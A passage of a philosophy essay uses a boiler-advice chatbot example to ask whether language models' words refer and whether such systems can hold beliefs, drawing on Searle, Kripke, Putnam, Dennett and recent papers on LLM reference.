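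These two cases show that a belief can be about something the believer learns of through another person, but they don't show that the adviser has such beliefs. The blind woman has ridden on buses and the commander has stood on other hills, so each adds the report to an understanding that came partly from their own experience. The adviser has received only text, so a critic can accept both cases and still doubt that its symbols mean anything to it.

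### Borrowed meaning

Harnad gave this doubt its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asks how the symbols in a system could have meaning for the system itself, when their meaning seems to depend on the meanings in our heads. He compares the system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A person who already spoke another language might eventually decipher it, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but someone learning a first language would go from one definition to the next without ever finding out what any of the words meant.

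Harnad's solution is to connect some symbols to the senses. Suppose a system can recognise horses and stripes through its camera, and has symbols for both. If someone then tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise the first zebra it sees. The word "zebra" gets its grounding from the other two symbols. On this account a system could get most of its vocabulary from other people, as we do, but not all of it. Mara's reports therefore don't help the adviser, because they reach it as more words, but a camera in the cellar might help. Even that might not be enough for Harnad, who according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has argued that a robot with grounded symbols would still lack the feeling of understanding.

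The dictionary is a somewhat unfair comparison for a language model, because the text people write contains more than definitions. It also records what happened when they opened valves, so boilers had some influence on what they wrote. Probes have found places and dates in the activity of Llama-2, which suggests that a model can extract much of the world's structure from such records. Harnad could answer that a structure is still not about anything in particular until something connects it to specific things in the world. That answer has some force, but it no longer depends on a learner who can only look up words in terms of other words.

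In a related complaint, Searle says that the intentionality computers appear to have is only in the minds of the people who program them, send in the input and interpret the output. Mara does the last two every evening. She knows that 88 is a temperature, and the reply cools the boiler only because she reads it as an instruction. If Searle is right, the adviser's states have only derived intentionality, like the plan of the cellar, and Mara is one of the people they derive it from.

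Dennett replies that our own intentionality is derived too. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) he imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to be frozen in a capsule until then. To keep the capsule safe, this person builds a robot that can move it, find energy and avoid dangers for four hundred years. The robot will have to deal with situations its builder never thought of, including other robots with plans of their own. Anyone who believes in derived intentionality will say that the robot's plans mean something only because of the builder's purposes. By the same reasoning, our own meanings are derived, because on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution we are also such robots, built by natural selection to preserve our genes.

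The more useful part of Dennett's story is that the robot's states guide it while the only person who could interpret them is frozen. This doesn't depend on our own meanings being derived from natural selection. A common objection is that they can't be, because natural selection has no purposes and interprets nothing, and that is a good objection to the word "derived". The robot's map of nearby power stations guides it without any reader, whereas a plan of the cellar does nothing until someone reads it. The adviser comes somewhere between the two. Its internal state leads from "88" to the advice about valve B without anyone reading that state, but the advice does nothing to the water unless Mara reads it. So there is a better case for calling the adviser's messages derived than its internal states.

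### Where the system ends

So far Mara has counted as outside the adviser, but the *systems reply* to Searle raises the possibility that she is part of a larger system. Its supporters agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only one component, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of characters, and that the whole system does understand. Searle replies that the man could memorise everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story is about hamburgers.

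Searle also finds it hard to see how a person who doesn't understand Chinese could combine with "bits of paper" to form something that does. Some of his critics answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that this remark showed he had misunderstood the systems reply. A program that could hold a conversation in Chinese would certainly fill more than a few sheets, and our sense that paper can't understand may come from picturing too little of it. Having the person memorise the program doesn't settle the matter either. Hardware that can't sort a list by itself can run a program that does, so a system may have abilities that the thing running it lacks.

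The philosopher David Cole suggests asking Searle's Chinese room personal questions in Chinese, such as how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would express memories and opinions that Searle doesn't have, and his own would play no part in producing them. Cole concludes that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, even though Searle carries out every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the *virtual mind reply* and compares such a mind to a video game character, which is distinct from the console that runs it.

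Cole's method also helps with the cellar example. Suppose someone asks Mara and the adviser separately whether it is safe to open valve B tonight. The adviser says yes, but Mara says no because the radiator in flat 3 is missing. If either of them has beliefs, these answers come from two believers, which is a reason to draw a boundary between them.

There are also reasons to draw the boundary around both Mara and the adviser. Mara can read the gauge, and the adviser can work out which valve to open. Together they can cool the boiler, which neither could do alone. Because the pair can see the gauge and turn the valve itself, it isn't a human-mediated system. *Functionalists*, who define mental states by their causes and effects rather than by what they are made of, seem to have no reason to deny that such a pair could have beliefs and intentions. Whether companies and other groups can be agents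 is a larger question of the same kind.

Stories about crowds make people doubt this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one from 1961 by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov. In it, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. Only the next day do they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, and Dneprov's hero takes their ignorance as proof that a simulation of thinking isn't thinking. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block has the entire population of China play the neurons of a single brain. In one telling, each citizen has a list of telephone numbers to call whenever their own phone rings, and the pattern of calls matches the pattern of firing in the brain of someone in pain. A functionalist about pain apparently has to say that China is in pain, even if every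 citizen is comfortable.

Block's case works best against functionalism about feelings. It is much less strange to say that a country believes something than that it feels something. People talk about what countries believe every day, though they may not mean it literally.

Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, had already tried to exclude such cases. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), he adds a condition to his account of pain: no organism that can feel pain has parts that separately have the kind of organisation pain requires. He wanted to avoid treating a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. If we extend the condition to belief, which Putnam doesn't do there, it rules out the pair in the cellar, because Mara, who is part of the pair, already has a mind.

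The clause is convenient but hard to justify. Taken strictly, it would mean that a pregnant woman could no longer feel pain once her fetus could. Block offers a stranger counterexample, in which tiny intelligent creatures in a distant part of the universe build ships that behave exactly like the particles in ordinary matter. You move there and eat the local food, and over the years these ships replace the matter in your body. You behave as you always did, and it is hard to believe that you no longer have a mind just because there are creatures inside your particles. If that is right, something can have a mind even when its parts have minds too. If the pair in the cellar has no mind of its own, there must be some other reason, such as how easily Mara and the adviser can disagree.

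In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum in New York, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers say that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook plays the role for him that memory plays for other people. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They see no reason in principle why another person couldn't play the same role. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might play it for the other.

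Mara doesn't do this for the adviser. She is often asleep or on another floor, and the adviser can only wait for her to type. It also shouldn't trust her automatically, because the needle sticks, and the reading she sends is new to it. A supporter of Clark and Chalmers might more plausibly count the adviser as part of Mara's mind, since she carries it in her pocket and consults it about valves much as Otto consults his notebook. But she remembers flat 3 before she does what it tells her, which is more like taking advice than remembering.

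### A test for the person in the loop

We can sort most of these cases by asking whether a device that only passes signals on could replace the person without changing what comes out, and whether what she passes on depends on her own judgement. Usually, such a device could replace her if and only if she exercises no judgement.

As with the nurse and the laboratory slip, it is better to ask this about each message than about each person. The answer also depends on what the person would have done in other circumstances. Even if Mara has opened valve B on ten evenings in a row without hesitating, she isn't a motor if she would have refused on the evening when the radiator was off the wall.

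If no judgement is involved, the person can count as part of the wiring. If a camera and a motor would be enough to give the adviser states about the boiler, the stand-in would be enough too, as long as he copied accurately. If they wouldn't be enough, then something other than the stand-in prevents the adviser from having those states.

When Mara uses her judgement, she gives the adviser her opinion of the gauge and decides what to do with the valve. A sensor and a motor couldn't form an opinion or make a decision. The causal chain still connects the adviser and the boiler in both directions, but it now runs through Mara's beliefs and choices.

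The case is different when the person inside uses his own judgement, because any beliefs and intentions behind the system's actions are then his. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a mechanical figure in Turkish dress that sat at a cabinet and played chess, usually very well. A man hidden in the cabinet chose the moves, and nobody who knew about him would have credited the figure with a plan. Unlike the man in Searle's room, he understood the game. Likewise, if a heating engineer in a call centre secretly wrote all the adviser's replies, any beliefs behind them would be his.

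The test is less conclusive if the engineer only reads the adviser's drafts and rewrites one in twenty. The rewritten message expresses his beliefs about the boiler. The adviser wrote the other nineteen, but Mara received them only because the engineer thought they were right.

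## How words can be about things the speaker has never met

Harnad allowed a system to learn most of its words from other people, provided its own senses supplied the rest. But people use many words without help from their senses. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, yet we talk about him without difficulty. Philosophers today usually explain this less by what each of us knows about Napoleon than by how his name reached us. If they are right, the adviser's inability to see for itself may matter less than its place in a chain of speakers.

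### From the baptism to the borrower

Saul Kripke argued against the older view that a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker has in mind, in 1970 lectures later published as *Naming and Necessity*. He noted that many people know nothing about Richard Feynman except that he was a famous physicist. That description fits many physicists, but these speakers still refer to Feynman when they use his name.

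In Kripke's own picture, somebody first names a thing, perhaps by pointing at it, in what Kripke calls an initial baptism. Other speakers then pick up the name and pass it on, and each of them has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark, he lacks that intention, so when he uses the name for his pet he isn't referring to the emperor.

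The heating engineer who fitted the valves in Mara's cellar painted a letter on each handle. The previous caretaker used the letters when he told Mara about the job over the phone, Mara used them when she described the cellar to the adviser, and the adviser now writes "valve B" in its replies. During that phone call, Mara could already ask about valve B, though she had never seen it and had no idea what it did. This is *reference borrowing*. She could refer to a valve she had never met because she got its name from a speaker whose own use of the name led back to it.

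A speaker can refer to someone by name even when what they believe about that person is false. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student named Luke who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved that. If Luke texts the claim to a friend, he has clearly said something false about Peano. But the older view, on which a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's description, implies that he has said something true about Gödel.

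### Experts and surroundings

Putnam makes a similar case for words that stand for kinds of things. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, because his idea of each is the same, roughly a large tree that loses its leaves. But if he points at an elm and says "that's a beech", he is wrong, so his two words must mean different trees. He explains this by a *division of linguistic labour*. Some members of the community can tell the trees apart, and everyone else's words mean what theirs do. On Putnam's account, the word "elm" as used by Fodor's man already referred to elms before he asked the botanist.

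The speaker's surroundings also affect what a word is about. Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam holds that people on Earth were nevertheless talking about H₂O when they said "water", and their doubles on Twin Earth about XYZ, because the word had come into use around a different liquid on each planet. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the objection that "water" covered both liquids until chemists narrowed its meaning. They answer that chemists discovered that water was H₂O and didn't change what the word meant. *Semantic externalism* is the general view that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and community.

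Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to beliefs in 1979. A man who knows he has had arthritis in his wrists and fingers for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says that arthritis affects only joints. The man could reply that by "arthritis" he just means whatever is in his thigh, but he defers to the doctor and asks what else might be wrong with his leg. According to Burge, the man had falsely believed that he had arthritis in his thigh. Now suppose that he had grown up with the same body and the same experiences in a community where doctors used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His belief would have been true, and it wouldn't have been about arthritis. Burge concludes that the content of a person's beliefs depends partly on how other people use words.

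In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans distinguished two roles within such a community. *Producers* of a name know the thing it refers to, so they can recognise it and add new observations about it. *Consumers* only use the name and depend on producers for their information. Mara is now a producer of the name "valve B", and the adviser is at best a consumer. It may work out something about the valve that Mara hasn't thought of, but it can't observe that the handle is stiff.

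### Two chains for one boiler

When the adviser writes "your boiler", it relies on two chains of reference, one of which is for the general word "boiler". Engineers who built boilers wrote manuals for them, plumbers answered questions about them online, and tenants complained about them. Enough of these people could tell a boiler from a hot-water cylinder to count as Putnam's experts. Developers trained the adviser's language model on this kind of text. If reference can pass through that training, the adviser's word "boiler" refers to boilers.

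This chain doesn't lead to the boiler in Mara's cellar, because nobody has ever written about it online. The second chain goes through Mara, who looked at the boiler's gauge before she typed. Suppose a caretaker in the next street sends the same words as Mara and gets the same answer. Each answer is about the boiler of the person who asked, although the two texts are identical, as in the Twin Earth thought experiment.

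The dispute over language models is mostly about the first chain. The second chain is much shorter and has only one producer, so the adviser can't check what she says against anyone else's account.

### The octopus and the man in the chamber

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller deny that a system can learn meaning from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine two people who live alone on separate islands and write to each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things they write about, but it becomes good at predicting how each will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. When the woman on the other island describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can reply convincingly with praise. But when a bear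 attacks her, she writes that she has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

The octopus's failure to help with the bear shows how little it knows, but whether its words refer is a separate question. Luke couldn't answer questions about Peano's work either. The octopus also fails partly because it has read only two people's messages. The text used to train a language model includes many accounts of bears and home-made weapons, and Mara's adviser responds sensibly when she reports that the pipes are banging.

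Bender and Koller's main claim doesn't depend on the bear. According to Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, they claim that the octopus could use the word "coconut" perfectly and still not know what it means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word to anything there. Koch replies that being able to make this connection isn't an adequate test for reference. If Kripke and Putnam are right, the reply seems right too, since Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms even though he couldn't recognize them by sight.

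Mandelkern and Linzen make the externalist case most directly. Suppose that ants crawling over sand happen to trace the shapes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing, but if Luke texts the same letters, he has said something false. The difference is that Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. He need not have met Peano or know much about him. A language model also gets the name from that community's text. It therefore receives form with a history, not form alone as the sceptic claims, and that history can connect a word to its referent even if the word's user has no access to it.

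On this view, whether a language model's words can be about things it has never met depends on whether it belongs to our speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen observe that chatbots talk with us in fairly ordinary ways. They also observe that a common requirement for membership is the ability to draw the usual inferences from a word, which a text-trained system could well have. For example, if Mara writes that the boiler is a condensing model, the adviser can infer that it has a drain for the condensate. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to prove that language models belong to our speech community.

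They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. He reads and sends text on a screen that responds to his brainwaves, and over time he learns to use it competently. They expect most people to agree that Izzy can refer to Peano, or to the world outside when he writes "Get me out of here!" His contact with the world is very like the adviser's. But Izzy is human, and we probably assume from the start that he means something by what he writes. If that assumption is why we agree that he refers, his case shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but not that a system without his mind could refer too.

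### Whether borrowing takes an intention

In Kripke's account, a speaker who picks up a word from others must intend to use it with the same reference they do. The externalist case for language models may therefore fail if the models can't have intentions.

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish more and less demanding versions of this requirement. Luke intends to use "Peano" for whoever proved incompleteness, but he refers to Peano anyway, so an intention based on his beliefs about the man doesn't determine whom he refers to. He also doesn't need to think explicitly about his speech community, since small children refer to things without doing so. At most he needs an implicit intention to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have even that intention, and they warn against holding a model to a higher standard than a child.

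In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the implicit intention is necessary and that language models can't have it. Their main evidence comes from ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention determines what she said, even when her listeners reasonably interpret it differently. If a system has no such intention, they argue, nothing determines what its words mean. They say that we treat its output as though a competent speaker had produced it, and they call the meaning that comes from this pretence *ersatz*.

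This applies to much of what the adviser writes. Suppose it sends "Open valve B and then feel the pump. If it's very hot, stop." Mara will probably take "it" to be the pump. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, she can't be right or wrong, because the adviser meant neither the pump nor the valve.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue less convincingly that models lack intentions than that speakers need them. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, so nothing inside the model could settle the meaning. But that is only the model's first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the model starts with a fixed list of numbers for each word, or part of a word, and then revises the list at every layer using the words that came before. The numbers for "boiler" after a sentence about valves can therefore differ from those in a recipe, where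 the word can mean a chicken too tough to roast. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a model stores information only about sequences of tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the places and dates that researchers have read from the activity of Llama-2.

The argument about randomness is stronger. A language model usually picks each token partly by chance. When Sita chooses between two wordings, both say what she believes, but two runs of a model on the same question can give contradictory answers. If the adviser were asked ten times what "it" referred to, and answered the pump five times and the valve five times, we would have little reason to think it had meant either. If it answered the pump every time, the case for an intention would be better, although the answers might only reflect how readers usually interpret such a sentence.

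Koch disagrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about what externalism about names requires. Like most people in the debate, he assumes that language models have no mental states in our sense, but he argues that the theory requires no intention that a model couldn't have. Instead, he says, training must preserve the reference of the words in the data. He extends this conclusion from names to a wider class he calls paradigm terms. Green replies in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that this strategy is needlessly controversial. He prefers an account based on the work of J. L. Austin, who studied what people do by saying things. Koch defends his use of Kripke against that alternative in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025).

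*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a third position. It argues that a model's names don't belong to human chains of communication, but that its outputs can still have meaning and truth-value. Its subtitle mentions "design intention", which suggests that the system's builders provide what the system lacks.

The adviser's response to correction can show whether it defers to other speakers, as Burge's patient does. Suppose it has been calling the large tank beside the boiler "the boiler", and Mara writes that the plumber calls that tank the cylinder. If the adviser changes its word and also takes back what it said about the tank's burner, it is treating other people's use as the standard for its own. This is weaker evidence than it would be for a person, because developers train chatbots to please their users, and a system could agree with Mara without treating plumbers' use as the standard.

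### Internalist replies

Some linguists reject the externalist starting point. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, that people, not words, refer to things. On their view, letters on a screen prompt a reader's mind to build a meaning, and the ants' trail and Luke's text give the reader the same letters. The reader treats them differently because she assumes that someone meant something by Luke's text.

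They add that even if externalism is true of names and of words such as "water", it covers only a small part of language. The history of "democracy", for example, is hard to trace back to a particular thing in the world. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when the speaker is, and a language model has no obvious location. This objection limits the externalist argument, but it matters little in the cellar case, because "Valve B" is a name and "boiler" stands for a fairly definite kind of object. When the adviser writes "turn off the burner now", Mara's situation determines what time "now" refers to.

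Baggio and Murphy also see a problem with saying that a model's words mean nothing. If a model writes a biography of Peano, we want to be able to say which parts are true. If "Peano" in that text refers to nobody, then no sentence in it is true or false until a reader interprets it, and different readers may interpret it differently. Mara likewise wants to be able to say that the adviser was wrong about valve B. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that she may call the ersatz meaning false, which is enough for most practical purposes.

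### Libraries, librarians and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, look for a middle position. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare because the page's author was writing about him. Lederman and Mahowald call this *derivative* reference. Reference is *basic* if whoever produces the words has beliefs, desires and intentions. A library can provide only derivative reference, but a librarian, who has all three, can also introduce something new.

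Unlike photocopiers, language models often write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these sentences can still be derivatively meaningful. A program that copies single words at random might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by luck, but they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. A program that takes real sentences and swaps the names could print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program keeps the structure of the original. They think a language model similarly passes on the *intelligibility* of its training text, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

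Hattiangadi and Schoubye object with the example of a community whose language has the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would plausibly end up with the same internal settings and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that the model isn't responding to intelligibility. The example doesn't seem to show this, because the people in it understand their own language, and the text is as intelligible to them as ours is to us. An externalist would also expect two identical models to mean different things if they learned from different communities, just as people on Earth and Twin Earth do.

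New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training data called him that, so the model can't have copied the reference along with the name. They also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, so that the things being named would be new too.

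Something similar could happen in the cellar. Mara mentions an unmarked valve behind the pump, the adviser writes "let's call it valve E", and they both use the name from then on. This looks like a baptism by a system that has never encountered the valve. Kripke allows baptisms by description. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, for example, could use "Neptune" for the planet that was disturbing the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it through a telescope. Although all the words in such a description may already refer, somebody still has to decide that the new name will stand for whatever fits it, and Lederman and Mahowald ask who does so here.

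Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who could supply the intention. The first is the people who rate a model's answers during training, but models that haven't gone through that stage could probably manage the task too. The second is the developers. But if one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything. The third is the user, and in the cellar Mara is an obvious candidate, since she accepts the new name and keeps using it. But Lederman and Mahowald imagine a computer that feeds the model random prompts until one happens to be the request for a historical figure, and they think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre. The fourth is the reader, which they find most promising, though they doubt that it can explain why a sentence written by a person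 has meaning when the same sentence formed by the wind does not.

Their answer to the third option depends on a judgement about a strange case, and not everyone will share that judgement. Mara also seems to deserve some of the credit for "valve E", because her description singles out the valve. The test is still useful because it rules out the possibility that the model simply copied the reference. But their evidence is thin. They describe a single answer from ChatGPT and say that establishing how reliable the behaviour is would take much more work. They expected models to succeed with the pictures but didn't show that they do.

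### Tangled and empty chains

A name's reference can also change even when every speaker in the chain means to defer. Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island, and later speakers followed him. He had meant to use the name as his informants did, so by Kripke's rule it should still refer to that part of the mainland. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information speakers now associate with it, which for "Madagascar" is plainly the island.

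Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have adapted the idea for AI systems, arguing that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training, without needing any intention to do so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a name such as "Muhammad" has millions of bearers. If none of them is the dominant source, the model refers to nobody when it uses the name. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, a bank's chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

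Mara's adviser could run into the same trouble with "valve B". Suppose its training text included the maker's manual for her boiler, which uses "valve B" for the drain valve, while the engineer painted a B on the valve that feeds the radiators. When the adviser writes "open valve B two turns", it might be drawing on the manual or on Mara's messages. She will open the valve marked B in either case, so we can't tell from her action which valve the message was about, but we might be able to tell from the message's source. If the adviser reached its answer from what Mara had told it about the radiators, there is a good case that it meant the radiator valve. If it was repeating a line from the manual, it meant the drain valve, or nothing definite.

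Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, identifies a gap in the externalist account. He accepts that a model can inherit reference from human use, but says that a causal chain doesn't explain how the right associations become active in a given context, such as those of Paris in France rather than Paris in Texas. An expression's *referential profile*, in his terms, is the whole set of descriptions, memories, inferences, social uses and habits of correction through which it comes to pick something out. People build these profiles partly from perception and memory. A model has neither in the human sense, so he thinks it can hold a profile only as numerical relations learned from human text. The proposal fits the valve example, because both causal chains reach the adviser and which one fixes the reference must depend on what the adviser does with them.

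A chain can also fail because it has no producer at its start. Le Verrier later used the same method to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and people called the supposed planet Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Everyone who used the name was a consumer, and their intention to use it as others did connected them only to one another. A name can still refer after all its producers have died, as "Napoleon" does, but it must have had a producer at some point, or at least a description that something fits.

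Language models could create empty chains of their own. A model might invent a boiler part, several websites might copy the passage, and the next model might learn the word from them. The word would have a history of use and might appear in fluent sentences, but nobody would ever have touched the part. The same could happen with "valve E" in the cellar if Mara had mistaken a bracket for a valve in the dark, and the adviser could go on giving advice about valve E for weeks.

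### Words that refer and systems that believe

Even if none of this goes wrong and "valve B" in the adviser's message refers to valve B, it doesn't follow that the adviser believes anything about the valve. A photocopy of the engineer's notes also refers to the valve, but the photocopier has no beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, so his argument couldn't establish that they have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein instead investigate whether the activity inside a model represents the world, and say that the text it produces isn't their main interest.

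Belief doesn't require a referring word either. A cat that sleeps against Mara's boiler every night plausibly believes the boiler is warm, though it has no word for it. So even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the adviser's messages mean nothing, the adviser might in principle still have beliefs about the boiler. They would deny this on separate grounds, because they also think a model has information only about tokens.

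Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to connect the two conclusions. Saying that ChatGPT intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre makes it easier to explain how it used the name and to predict how it would answer further questions about her. An interpretationist counts that as direct evidence that ChatGPT had this intention. Lederman and Mahowald consider this conclusion modest, because rabbits and spiders have beliefs and intentions too. For the adviser, the evidence would have to include more than the use of a name. If Mara reports that valve E has seized up, the adviser should stop suggesting that she turn it, and should remember why when she asks about the pump the next day.

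Burge argued that the man with the bad thigh had a belief about arthritis, though he misunderstood what arthritis was, because he shared the word with people who knew. If the adviser has a belief that it would express with the word "boiler", that belief could be about boilers for the same reason, however odd the adviser's ideas about them are. But Burge began with a patient who obviously had beliefs and asked only what they were about, so his argument can't show that the adviser has beliefs.

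## How connections to the world narrow what a state is about

A thermostat has no language, so its states can't get their subject matter from other speakers. If the state that makes it switch the boiler on is about anything, it must be because of the thermostat's own connections to things. Dennett uses this simple case to explain how such connections give a state its content. The explanation also applies to Mara's adviser, which has a great deal of language but few connections to things.

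### From thermostat to householder

Dennett first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and then withdraws most of them. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can safely say only that it can take something, A, to be too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F, it does K. Nothing in the device makes F mean "warm", because with a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train.

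He then improves the device step by step. He gives it a kind of eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is. He adds some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. The improved device can also choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and check the draught-proofing.

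Each addition makes the device more complicated inside, so a state that used only to close a switch can now have several causes and effects. The device might conclude that the room is too cold from a shiver, a remark or a date, and might respond by ordering oil or inspecting the windows. It would now be useless for controlling a water tank, because inputs such as shivering don't occur there. As we add connections, fewer interpretations make sense of all the device's states at once. Eventually only one is left in practice, though Dennett says that others always remain possible in principle. At that point we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room, but he thinks there is no magic moment at which it acquires them.

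Two of these additions depend on people. The ear is useless unless somebody speaks, and the dealer has to deliver the fuel. Dennett treats them as the same kind of improvement as the eye, so on his account a link through a person, which is the only kind Mara's adviser has, can help determine what a state is about.

### Counting the readings

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly connections to the world can rule out interpretations of a state. Suppose Mara sends the adviser only a number each evening, and the adviser has some state that changes with it. The correct interpretation of this state is that the water in the boiler is too hot, but 81 wrong interpretations fit equally well, including some about an oven, a water tank and a patient's blood pressure. Suppose also that each new independent connection rules out two thirds of the remaining wrong interpretations.

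When Mara starts reporting noises from the pipes, 27 wrong readings remain. Complaints about scalding taps reduce them to 9. The adviser then gives instructions about the burner and hears what happened, which leaves 3. Finally, it has Mara order a part for a particular model of boiler, and the part fits, which leaves 1. In general, *n* links leave 81/3ⁿ wrong readings.

Nobody knows how to count readings, and there is no reason to expect each link to rule out the same share of them. But the example shows why a few links of different kinds can rule out more readings than many of the same kind. If Mara types the number on the gauge and then sends a photograph of it, the photograph rules out almost nothing new, because both depend on the needle. Scalding taps are a different effect of the same heat, so a report of them can rule out readings that the gauge leaves open. This works even though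 Mara reports both, because a reading that fits one report may still not fit the other. Relying on her for both would matter if the question were whether to trust her, since she could be wrong about both.

The adviser's words are specific from the start, because "valve" means valve in the community that uses it. The calculation is about the internal state that produces the word. If the adviser said the right things about valves but its internal processing would have suited light switches equally well, that state would be less specific than the word.

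### Two boilers

On the last wrong reading, the adviser's state might be about another boiler. Suppose that number 14, next door, has a boiler of the same make and age, with the same letters on the valves. Any state that fits Mara's boiler also fits that one, and adding details true of both won't separate them. For the thermostat, Dennett's solution is physical attachment: "The belief is about the boiler because it is fastened to the boiler." He says the same about people. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the one in your own cellar, not its double on Twin Earth.

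Only Mara connects the adviser to a boiler, and she renews the connection with each message. One Tuesday the landlord moves her to number 14, and she types "gauge says 82" without mentioning the move. Since she is looking at the second boiler, her message is about that one, and so, presumably, is the state it produces in the adviser. But the adviser also has a record about the first boiler from Monday, when the gauge read 88 and she opened valve B two turns. If it now concludes that opening the valve has cooled the water by six degrees, it has combined one boiler's valve with the other's temperature. The conclusion is wrong, but it is hard to say which boiler it is wrong about. After a few months nearly all the adviser's information will have come from number 14, and Evans's account of how "Madagascar" changed its reference suggests that "your boiler" will by then refer to the boiler there,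 though there needn't be an exact day when the reference changes.

Dennett expects a well-connected system to notice if we put it in different surroundings, because its senses will pick up the difference and change its state. A camera would have shown the adviser a different wall, but here the adviser learns of a difference only if Mara describes it, and "gauge says 82" fits both boilers. The pump at number 14 may have no puddle under it, but Mara never mentioned the puddle under the first pump. Even if she writes that the pump is dry, the adviser may reasonably suppose that somebody has fixed a leak.

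But Mara can clear up the confusion by saying "this is number 14 now", and a temperature sensor can't. If a plumber moved the sensor next door, it would keep sending numbers with no sign that they came from somewhere else. So a person who links a system to the world can easily move without the system noticing, but can also report the move. Mara could make the same kind of mistake if somebody replaced her boiler overnight with a perfect copy, but that would take a good deal of effort, whereas misleading the adviser takes none.

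### An interpreter who sees only answers

Donald Davidson relied on the importance of such connections to criticize Alan Turing's test for machine thought. In the version Turing published in 1950, an interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. *Turing's Test* (Davidson, 1990) points out that any object could take this test. Even a pebble would get a score, since the interrogator might take its silence for that of "an especially truculent woman". Davidson simplifies the test by hiding only one object and asking the interrogator whether it thinks.

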